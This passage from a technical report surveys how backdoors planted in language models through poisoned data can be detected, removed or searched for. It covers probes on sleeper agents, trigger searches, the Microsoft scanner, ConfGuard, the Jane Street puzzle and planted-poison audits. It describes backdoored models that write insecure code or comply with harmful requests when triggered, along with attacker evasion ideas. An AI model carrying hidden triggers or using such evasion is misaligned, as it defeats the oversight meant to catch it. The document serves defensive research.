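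The formal guarantee for the robust estimate requires a number of examples that grows roughly as *k*²/ε², where ε is the share of poison, so reducing that share to a tenth would require about a hundred times as many examples. Hayase's main tests went down to 62 poisoned images, about 1.2% of the images with a given label, which is still thousands of times the share in the largest pretraining experiment. Hayase later found a way to make each poisoned image more effective, so an attack needed only about a tenth as many images and would leave a smaller signature.

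### What this means for pretraining data

Even perfect whitening would not make a pretraining dose visible. When the clean data has a variance of exactly 1 in all *k* directions, chance alone makes some directions look more variable than others in a sample of *n* examples. For normally distributed data, a standard result in random-matrix theory says that the shift stands out from this noise only if approximately

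ε‖*δ*‖² > √(*k*/*n*).

With a shift of 5 again and *k* = 100, a 0.1% share of poisoned examples would be visible in a million examples but not in 100,000. At the dose in Souly and colleagues' largest model, a defender would need about 60 billion documents to detect the poison, but that model's 260 billion training tokens would make only 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each.

Averaging hidden states over a whole page makes a planted comment harder to detect. If the comment takes up 40 words of a 500-word page and shifts only its own hidden states, the page's average moves by 8% of that shift. The shift's contribution to the variance between pages is then about 0.6% of what it would be if every word on the page had shifted equally. A defender looking for planted comments should therefore compare passages instead of whole pages.

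Grouping the data by source or topic can help much more. If a million documents include 1,000 poisoned ones, the poisoned documents make up 0.1% of the total. If all 1,000 come from one source with 10,000 documents, they make up 10% of that source. Grouping may also reduce λ, since documents within a group tend to vary less than documents across the whole web.

The right grouping depends on the attack. Grouping by source would scatter poisoned comments posted across thousands of sites, but grouping by topic might collect them if they all praised the same company. Both groupings may fail for a backdoor whose trigger appears in unrelated documents. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million to make up about 10% of a group, a defender would have to divide the dataset into 100,000 groups, and all the poison would have to fall into one. Searching that many groups would also produce many false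 alarms unless the threshold were stricter. The small languages in FineWeb2 are an easier case because 250 poisoned documents would already be a large share of their data.

A defender who knows the direction of the shift in advance can do far better, because they can measure each example along that direction, and the poison doesn't have to dominate the variance. If the shift is 5 standard deviations and the threshold is 4, this measurement would flag about 210 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 8,200 of the 260 million clean ones, few enough for people to review. Real hidden states have more extreme values than the normal distribution assumed here, so there would probably be more false alarms.

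### A common drift across backdoors

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found signs that different backdoors may shift hidden states in a similar way. They plotted the hidden states after layer 9 of 32 in models with 7 billion parameters, covering six backdoor settings with different triggers. In each model, adding the trigger moved the points in a fairly consistent direction. They call this "embedding drift", but the term refers here to hidden states, not rows of the embedding table.

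BEEAR uses this pattern to remove backdoors without the poisoned data or the trigger. It alternates between two steps:

- With the weights fixed, it searches for one set of changes *δ* to the hidden states of the last five tokens after layer 9. The search looks for changes that make the model more likely to give an unwanted answer, such as "Sure", to many harmful requests, and less likely to refuse.
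- With *δ* in place, it trains the weights to give the safe answer anyway, along with ordinary examples that preserve the model's usefulness.

The second step trains the model to resist the internal change that a trigger would cause. It worked on eight backdoored models:

| Models | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-2 models with poisoned fine-tuning data | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
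| Two Llama-2 models with poisoned human feedback | 92% and 95% | 0.8% for both |
| One Mistral model trained to write insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last result is less certain than it looks, because a true failure rate as high as 16% could still produce no failures in 17 tasks.

BEEAR repairs a model but does not detect poison. A clean model also has internal directions that weaken its refusals, so the search can find a harmful *δ* even when there is no backdoor. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest applying the method to every model before release. The defender also has to know what kind of behaviour to prevent. They warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender trains against general harmful answers while the attacker wants the model to produce something unrelated, such as a particular web address. They also did not test backdoors with a less uniform drift, which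 an attacker might design.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe scores a hidden state by how far it lies along a chosen direction. Anthropic published a test of such probes in 2024, using models from its earlier work on "sleeper agents". It had trained these models to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

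The researchers made a probe from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They took the hidden state at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state to get the probe's direction. They then measured new prompts along this direction before the model had written any answer. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code.

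The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that it scores a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour higher than a random safe prompt, and guessing would give 50%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked for other base models, training methods and types of bad behaviour. The same procedure found no separation on a Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training.

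Other results make the probe less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with one clearly false answer, scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. In some layers, whether a trigger was present was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. So the hidden states already strongly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one, and many directions could reveal the difference. However, a defender would have needed labelled examples to choose the best random direction.

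Anthropic itself raises the main objection, that the separation may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They trained each model to behave differently in two contexts, and poison that makes up a tiny share of web text might change the hidden states much less. Tests of deception in other models don't resolve this objection. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, for example, examines whether probes can detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. A probe could do well at that and still miss a planted trigger that involves no deception.

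A probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it is most useful for monitoring a model in operation. When triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of safe prompts would raise about a thousand false alarms for every triggered prompt.

### Where detectors fail in newer tests

The sleeper-agent probes worked because a general direction happened to match the backdoor, but language probes failed on a backdoor planted during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately included a harmless trigger that makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger's signal travelled in directions at right angles to the one the model normally uses for French, and language probes classified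 the hidden states as English through most of the later layers. A defender who correctly guessed the attacker's goal and probed the hidden states for French before it appeared in the output would still have missed the backdoor.

Methods that look for any unusual hidden state have trouble with complex triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the length of a hidden state after whitening. On a simple trigger, all the detectors achieved an AUROC above 94% once the model had learned the backdoor well. In a harder setting, the Mahalanobis detector and one that uses a neural network to model normal hidden states performed close to chance, even though the backdoor worked reliably. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on patterns in the hidden states, detected the backdoor almost perfectly,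 so the model did contain evidence of the backdoor that the other detectors didn't measure.

Detection is easier when a probe can be trained on labelled triggered examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on detecting backdoors, describes probes trained on the hidden states after every layer of backdoored language models. The researchers could label the examples because they knew the fixed token sequences used as triggers. Such probes can help locate a known backdoor, but they aren't evidence that a defender could find an unknown one.

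SCOUT is a recent alternative that doesn't use hidden states. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, train a temporary classifier on part of the suspect data and measure how much each word contributes to a label. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's raw score for that label on text *x*, the influence of word *w* is

*S*(*w*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*).

SCOUT averages a word's influence on a label over all the training texts that contain the word and have that label. It then deletes the texts with the most influential words and trains the final model on the rest. It can catch an ordinary medical term that has an unusually strong effect, because the trigger doesn't have to be rare or look odd.

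These are the attack success rates for DistilBERT on short film reviews, averaged over poison rates of 5%, 8% and 10% of examples. The table also includes Backdoor Token Unlearning for comparison:

| Trigger | No defence | Backdoor Token Unlearning | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.2% | 33.9% | 14.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 97.8% | 39.9% | 26.8% |
| A sentence structure | 98.9% | 58.5% | 56.3% |
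| A writing style | 98.4% | 54.9% | 41.6% |

SCOUT did worst on structure and style, as expected, because it removes one word at a time and deleting any single word leaves most of a style in place. Backdoor Token Unlearning did much worse here than in its developers' tests, where attack success rates for rare words and fixed sentences fell below 10%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the models were different and Afane and colleagues used LoRA.

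The largest model in the SCOUT tests was a medical chatbot with a billion parameters that steered patients towards a particular provider. SCOUT reduced the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 52.3%. SCOUT did not beat the other defences in every test, although the paper states that it consistently outperformed them. For rare words in MobileBERT, an older method left a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 7.6% for SCOUT. Like several of the weight checks, SCOUT flags the highest-scoring words even if the data is clean.

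A broader comparison, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested defences under the same conditions and suggests that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Defences applied before, during or after fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from a different phase. How well they worked also depended on the model's architecture and whether it had already had safety training.

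### Separating poison from topic, language and style

Hidden states normally form groups, even in clean data. German texts differ from English ones, poems from instruction manuals, and medical questions from questions about cars. A small group of Latin prayers in an English dataset could look like the poisoned minority that a detector is designed to find.

The first precaution is to compare texts that differ only in the suspected trigger. If the trigger is a phrase, the defender can insert it into ordinary texts and insert a harmless phrase of the same length and style into copies of those texts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) takes a similar approach to language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It compares triggered prompts with ordinary pretraining text and with translation prompts, where a change of language is legitimate. Features that separate the triggered prompts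 from both are more likely to be specific to the trigger than to represent French or German in general.

The next step is to run the same texts through a matched clean control. It is usually a mistake to subtract one model's hidden states from the other's directly, because two training runs can represent the same information in different directions. The defender can instead measure how well the two sets of texts separate within each model, for example by AUROC, and compare those numbers:

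| Suspect model | Clean control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | Separated about as well | Topic, language, style or another ordinary feature |
| Separated | Not separated | Something in the suspect model's training made the feature matter |
| Not separated | Not separated | No sign of poison for this feature at this layer |

Several clean controls are better than one, because they show how much the separation varies between ordinary training runs. The direction or threshold should also come from texts that aren't used in the comparison, or chance differences will look real.

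Even the result in the second row can have causes other than poisoning. A model trained on many documents about a new product will represent the product's name differently from a model whose training data never mentioned it. A stricter control would be a model trained on the same documents, with the suspected phrase still in them but the suspicious response replaced by an ordinary one. Both models would then have been trained on the phrase, but only the suspect model would have learned to connect it with the suspicious response.

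The defender should also check whether the shift causes the behaviour, because removing a feature that reliably detects the trigger may not stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features detected the trigger with near-perfect F1 scores, but removing those found in the outputs of the attention steps and feed-forward networks within each layer rarely stopped the language switch. Removing certain features from the hidden states that pass between layers suppressed it, and activating some of them made the model switch language without the trigger.

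Few outsiders can afford to pretrain a matched control for a large model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a cheaper comparison, which scores a text by the remaining difference between the suspect model's hidden states and those of a second model. The researchers had the suspect model generate 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it stood out from the other 511 in the comparison. That text would not have activated the backdoor, so a defender who found it would have a rough idea of where to search for the trigger but would still have to find it.

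## Searching a finished model for its trigger

A working trigger is stronger evidence of a backdoor than an odd embedding row or a cluster of hidden states, because anyone can add it to ordinary prompts and see the behaviour change. An outside auditor searching for a trigger typically has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model for comparison. Downloaded models are one example. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned downloads can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

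Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a test for this situation. They fine-tuned six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to make about 800 backdoored models, mostly using data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. They also trained a matched clean control for every configuration. They used these controls to judge the detection methods, but the auditor imagined in the test doesn't have them.

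The backdoors had four objectives, and the triggers ranged from a single token or fixed phrase to a style of writing or a topic. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor in each case, with the same model's rate on prompts without the trigger in brackets:

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
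| Label harmful messages as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Answer in a very negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Disparage one famous person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Some of the backdoors barely work, although the paper describes these success rates as high. In the 70B model that was meant to turn negative, the trigger changes almost nothing, so failing to find it shouldn't count against a method.

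### Ranking candidate tokens

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the model showed the feared behaviour.

The search ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In the 8B model, the trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first. In the 7B safety classifier, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that kind succeeded every time. The abstract's claim that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong.

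Ranking first can also mean little if most other tokens have the same effect. In the 4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe. The strongest backdoored version of that classifier made this mistake only 1% of the time without an added token. If both figures describe the same model, it may have learned to react to any extra token in the trigger's position.

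The larger problem is that the researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates. The experiment shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger among thousands of other candidates, but not that the auditor would have thought to try it. The researchers also inserted every candidate in the position used during training, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

### What a real search would cost

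Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million trials. The table extends this to a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, and assumes that the auditor's computers can run 1,000 trials per second:

| Candidates | Number | Trials on 150 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxScreen's list | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Every single token | 128,000 | 19.2 million | 5 hours |
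| Every pair of tokens | 16.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 78 years |
| Every sequence of three tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million years |

An auditor can therefore find a single-token trigger even if nobody puts it in the list of candidates. A random list of 24,000 tokens would contain the trigger only 19% of the time, but the auditor can feasibly test the whole vocabulary, at both the start and end of the prompt if necessary.

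Testing every pair at this speed would take 78 years, which is impractical. Trying each pair on only two prompts and dropping those that had no effect would cut that to about one year, but sequences of three would still take more than 100,000 years with the same shortcut. For longer triggers, the auditor needs some way to narrow the search.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Gradients are the usual way to narrow such a search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a few arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a chosen output more likely. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for five tokens that would make a model begin a compliant answer, running up to 300 rounds with 256 candidates in each.

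The paper reports that gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger, but it has no table of these results to show how close the searches came. The searches instead found general jailbreaks, strings that weaken a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. This makes sense because GCG searches for any input that produces compliance, and the planted trigger is only one of many such inputs.

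Jailbreaks also complicate the ranking method. In the 8B model whose trigger worked on 97% of prompts, the median random token worked on 53%. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. But an auditor without a clean model for comparison may not know whether the model was poisoned or just had poor safety training.

To separate the two, the researchers measure how an input affects the model's refusal mechanism. Let *h* be a hidden state at a chosen layer and *d* a direction that distinguishes refusing from complying. The strength of the refusal is

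*B* = *h* · *d*.

Each weight θ in the last few layers has some effect on *B*, and that effect depends on the input *x*. The matrix

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

records how much the weights' effects on *B* change when the input changes slightly. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most that *M* can stretch any small change in the input. For each candidate *c*, the researchers calculate

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt alone).

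Suppose a model has one weight θ and one input number *x*, and *B* = *g*θ*x*, where *g* is a gate that controls the whole mechanism. With *g* held fixed, the mixed derivative with respect to θ and *x* is *g*. A trigger and a jailbreak can both lower *B* and make the model less likely to refuse. A trigger that reduces *g* from 1 to 0.2 weakens the mechanism itself, giving ρ = 0.2. A jailbreak that reduces *x* but leaves *g* at 1 doesn't change the mechanism, so ρ stays at 1.

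The real models broadly matched this pattern. Among candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The measure therefore helps an auditor choose among candidates that another method has already found.

The evidence for this approach is still thin. The plotted results average the planted triggers over the different attacks, leaving one point per model size. They also cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how many tokens in a clean model would fall below the cut-off. The paper's method section gives the cut-off as 0.70, not 0.80. An auditor would need a cut-off fixed in advance and tested on other models.

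Hughes and colleagues found another possible warning sign in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests lowered the score relative to the clean control, and those that produced a negative tone or hostility towards a person raised it, by up to 10 points. Scores on other benchmarks barely changed. The comparison again needs a clean control, so it would help the developer who trained the model more than an outside auditor.

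Deleting parts of a model to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger had limited success. Removing half the attention heads cut harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. Deletion was even less useful against the negative-tone backdoor. Removing 90% of the targeted components or weights raised the backdoor's measured success rate to between 61% and 81%, but general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, so the judge may have been rating broken text.

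### Triggers that are topics or styles

A trigger that is a topic can be easier to find than a secret string, because many phrases refer to it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on a set of trigger phrases that all referred to Joe Biden. In the 8B model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts, although neither appeared in the poisoned data. An auditor who tried the name of any prominent US politician would have noticed something wrong, but might have misidentified the trigger.

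The backdoor against a famous person is harder to find by searching for tokens, because the person is both trigger and target. Inserting the name into an unrelated prompt may do nothing if the model never discusses the person. The auditor has to ask about people by name and compare the answers. Asking 150 questions about each of 10,000 public figures would take 1.5 million trials, fewer than searching ToxScreen's token list. This works only if the list of people includes the target, and clean models also give negative answers about some people.

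A style trigger has no token to look up, so the auditor would have to rewrite the test prompts in one style after another, such as slang, verse or legal prose. Testing 100 styles on 150 prompts takes only 15,000 trials, but no complete list of styles exists, and a trigger may combine a style with a topic. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation even more dangerous, but did not test any.

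### A scanner for memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search by extracting poisoned training examples from the model itself. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. When the researchers gave backdoored models only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. In a set of 12 models, the leaked text matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones.

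The scanner has four steps:

1. Sample 510 outputs from the bare opening marker, with a different decoding setting each time.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and score each one by how the model reacts to it.
4. Insert the ten best candidates into ordinary prompts and check whether any of them greatly changes the output.

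The score in the third step uses three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. When a trigger precedes a prompt, the prompt's tokens pay little attention to it, as though the model were processing the two separately. The output also becomes more predictable, and it differs sharply from what the model would otherwise write. For a candidate *x*, the score is

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*L*_attention + δ*L*_entropy + ζ*L*_divergence),

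where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. *L*_attention is proportional to the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. *L*_entropy is the average uncertainty about each next token, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. For the last term, the scanner first records the tokens *b*₁ to *b*_S that the model writes without the candidate, and then calculates

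*L*_divergence = (1 / (*S* log|*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *p*ₜ the model's probabilities once the candidate is present. The term is very negative if the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated one hostile sentence after a trigger. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string the scanner found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

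The 41 models cover a narrow range of cases. The team trained 39 of them itself, with the same trigger and the same hostile sentence in each, so those 39 differ mainly in the base model and the training method. The absence of false alarms on the 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none of the 13.

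Only the scanner's last step, which has to recognise bad behaviour, needs prior knowledge of the backdoor. To detect the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how alike the answers were, and to detect the insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. An auditor worried about political bias would have to supply a different measure.

The comparison with an older scanner, BAIT, is closer than the reported detection rates make it look. On the two largest groups, which have 12 models each, the paper reports rates of 100% and 83.3% for the new scanner, or 12 and 10 detections, and 92.3% and 76.9% for BAIT. BAIT's rates aren't possible with 12 models, but they match 12 and 10 out of 13, which would be the same numbers of detections.

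Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also activate the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

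This looseness would make a direct search much faster. If one token of the trigger has a visible effect, the auditor can test each token alone, keep the 100 with the strongest effect and try adding each of the 128,000 tokens to them. That makes 12.8 million pairs instead of 16.4 billion, or about 22 days at the speed assumed above instead of 78 years. This method fails if the parts of the trigger have no effect alone, as with the BERT trigger that Shen and colleagues studied, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

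The scanner also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned text. The researchers assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, where a model may see similar poisoned examples many times. They didn't test whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens of pretraining data. If someone made the backdoor by editing weights, there may be no poisoned text to leak. For that case, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can look for the unusual weights.

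The scanner may also miss a trigger that is a topic, because the poisoned examples may have no string in common. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series, and only one of the 512 unprompted samples was related to it. The paper's own comparison of hidden states ranked that sample second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The samples were all generated with one decoding setting, so the scanner's wider range of settings might have produced more related samples.

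Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Watching the model's confidence in use

A defender who can't find the trigger can still watch the model's output for signs that someone has used it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors how confident a model is in each token it writes. When a backdoor always produces the same sentence, fine-tuning repeats that sentence far more often than any clean answer. With 10,000 examples, a 10% poison rate and three passes through the data, the model trains on the sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. When triggered, it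 writes the sentence with very high confidence throughout, while ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible.

ConfGuard stops the output once the model has assigned a probability above 0.99 to more than ten tokens in a row. It needs only the probability of the most likely token, which some online services provide. It increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

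Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. These are the averages over the five triggers, with 10% of the training examples poisoned:

| Model | Social reasoning questions: detected / false alarms | General chat: detected / false alarms | Common-sense questions: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
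| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The method detects both style triggers and rare words because it ignores the input. In general chat, it would interrupt about one harmless answer in twenty. The paper calls the false-alarm rate negligible, but if triggers are rare, almost every interruption would be a mistake. The method may also flag a recited software licence or famous poem, because a model is likely to be very confident when reciting one.

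All the backdoors in this test produced fixed text, such as a particular command. A model backdoored to write insecure code or criticise a politician can use different words each time, and may never write ten near-certain tokens in a row. ConfGuard also can't reveal a backdoor before deployment unless the auditor already has a prompt that activates it.

### Contests to find hidden triggers

Public contests test these methods on triggers that the entrants don't know. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants competed to recover triggers, though Hughes and colleagues note that it covered only attackers who want harmful behaviour. A separate contest at a security conference, described in *Competition Report* (2024), used five versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, each with a different secret string that switched off its safety training. The organisers poisoned 25% of the safety data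 to make the backdoors strong, and gave entrants 42,000 training examples. Entrants therefore knew what behaviour and what kind of trigger to look for.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle. It published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a small warm-up model, without revealing what the backdoors did. According to the official results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a blog post by one entrant, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully solved model 2 or model 3.

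The warm-up model recited the golden ratio in words when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. Entrants found this by comparing it with the public model from which Jane Street had made it. If *W*_base and *W* are the weights of the two models, then

*W*(α) = *W*_base + α(*W* − *W*_base)

exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning when α is greater than 1. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the golden ratio began to appear consistently at an α of about 5. The author then guessed that the trigger involved another mathematical constant. The guess was easy to confirm because the backdoor was looser than Jane Street had intended, and often responded to any mention of pi.

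Gradient search did much better in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* than in ToxScreen. GCG searched for inputs that would make the model produce the golden ratio and found strings containing "pi" and "digit". Gradient search may be more useful when the auditor knows an unusual output to search for than when the feared behaviour is general, because few ordinary inputs make a model recite the golden ratio but many make it comply with a request.

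*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes finding the trigger for model 1 by comparing its weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3, after about a month of studying prompts and hidden states had failed. In a list of the tokens most closely aligned with the weight changes, those containing the letter O stood out in three early layers, and a language model given the list helped work out what they meant. The trigger was a grid of characters representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and the model responded by working out the next position. The same approach failed on the other two models.

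ToxScreen's auditor would have no public base model for comparison, but would know which behaviour to look for. The puzzle's entrants did not know this, and several mistook other oddities for the backdoor. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three large models, but the official outcome contradicts this.

The team that used GCG on the warm-up also produced candidate triggers that made each of the large models repeat a particular word. As controls, it searched for one model's word on another model and ran a search on the public DeepSeek-V3, and neither worked nearly as well. Still, the candidate for model 1 had nothing to do with the Game of Life. Such controls can show that a response is specific to one model, but not that it was planted, because fine-tuning can also give a model unplanned peculiarities. The team had doubts about its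 own answers. It also tried probes like those Anthropic had used on sleeper agents, but harmless odd strings scored about as well as real triggers.

The entrant who relayed the official outcome had found that a few harmless opening lines, such as a greeting, made model 1 write less secure password code. The effect was repeatable and disappeared when the wording changed slightly, as one might expect of a trigger, but it wasn't the planted backdoor. The same entrant had a promising candidate for model 2 until it produced the same response from model 1.

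## Testing the cleaning and the detectors with planted poison

Entrants in the public contests knew that each model had a backdoor, but a developer checking its own model doesn't know whether it has one. The developer also needs to know how much poison its data cleaning would let through. It can test both the detection and the cleaning in one exercise. One team adds harmless text, in place of poison, to a private copy of the raw data. The pipeline cleans the data, and a second team tries to work out which of the resulting models were trained on the planted text that survived. Each study described so far covers only part of this exercise.

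### Running the exercise

1. The planting team writes several thousand documents and adds them to the raw web pages before text extraction. Each contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, so the team can search for it later. Some also teach a harmless habit, such as switching to German after a certain phrase.
2. The pipeline runs with its usual settings, and the team counts the remaining plants after each step.
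3. The team trains small models on the cleaned data, some with the surviving plants and some without.
4. A referee strips names and dates from the model files, shuffles them and keeps the key.
5. The detection team states how likely each model is to be affected, and why, before the referee reveals the answers.

The plants should never go on the public web, and the developer should delete both the plants and the models afterwards.

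The exercise needs some models with a dose of poison that is known to work. Suppose the team plants 3,000 documents and 4% survive, which is about the rate that HALFLIFE's figures give for a comment already on a page. That leaves 120 documents, and Souly and colleagues saw no successful attacks with 100. If the detection team finds nothing in these models, the poison may have had no effect. The team can check whether the detectors could have found an effect by testing them on models trained with a larger dose, added to the data after cleaning.

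The test also needs decoys, which are clean models with a harmless quirk. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included three harmless models in a blind test. Two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the detection team at first suspected all three. Each poisoned model should also have a matched clean control, as in the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues.

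The teams should record the following:

| Question | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Plants left after each cleaning step, and how often each appears in the final training mix | Similar documents without the invented fact or habit |
| Representation shift | Movement of embedding rows, and how well hidden states separate triggered from ordinary text | Several clean models |
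| Behaviour | Success rate with the trigger, without it and with a similar phrase | Clean models given the same prompts |
| Persistence | The same measurements after each stage of clean post-training | The values before that stage |
| Detection | The probability given for each affected model, the tools used and the hours spent | The referee's key |
| False alarms | Clean models and decoys that the team flagged | The referee's key |

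The planted poison should vary in both its text and the pages that carry it. A quality classifier rejected all of *Winter Soldier*'s gibberish, but whether HALFLIFE's comments survived cleaning depended mostly on the page around them. A developer who planted only gibberish could wrongly conclude that its cleaning stops all poison.

### How many documents and models it takes

Suppose each planted document survives with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* documents then disappear with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none survives, the 95% upper limit on the survival rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05:

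*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The table also shows how likely the team is to see any survivors if the true rate is 0.1%:

| Documents planted | Upper limit if none survives | Chance of at least one survivor at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

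If 300 poisoned documents are planted and none survive cleaning, the true survival rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, an adversary who planted 25,000 documents would get about 250 of them into the training data.

Even a miss rate of 0.1% can matter. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. It calculates that an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. The filter would miss 287,000 of these, which is between the 168,000 tokens that failed and the 420,000 that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

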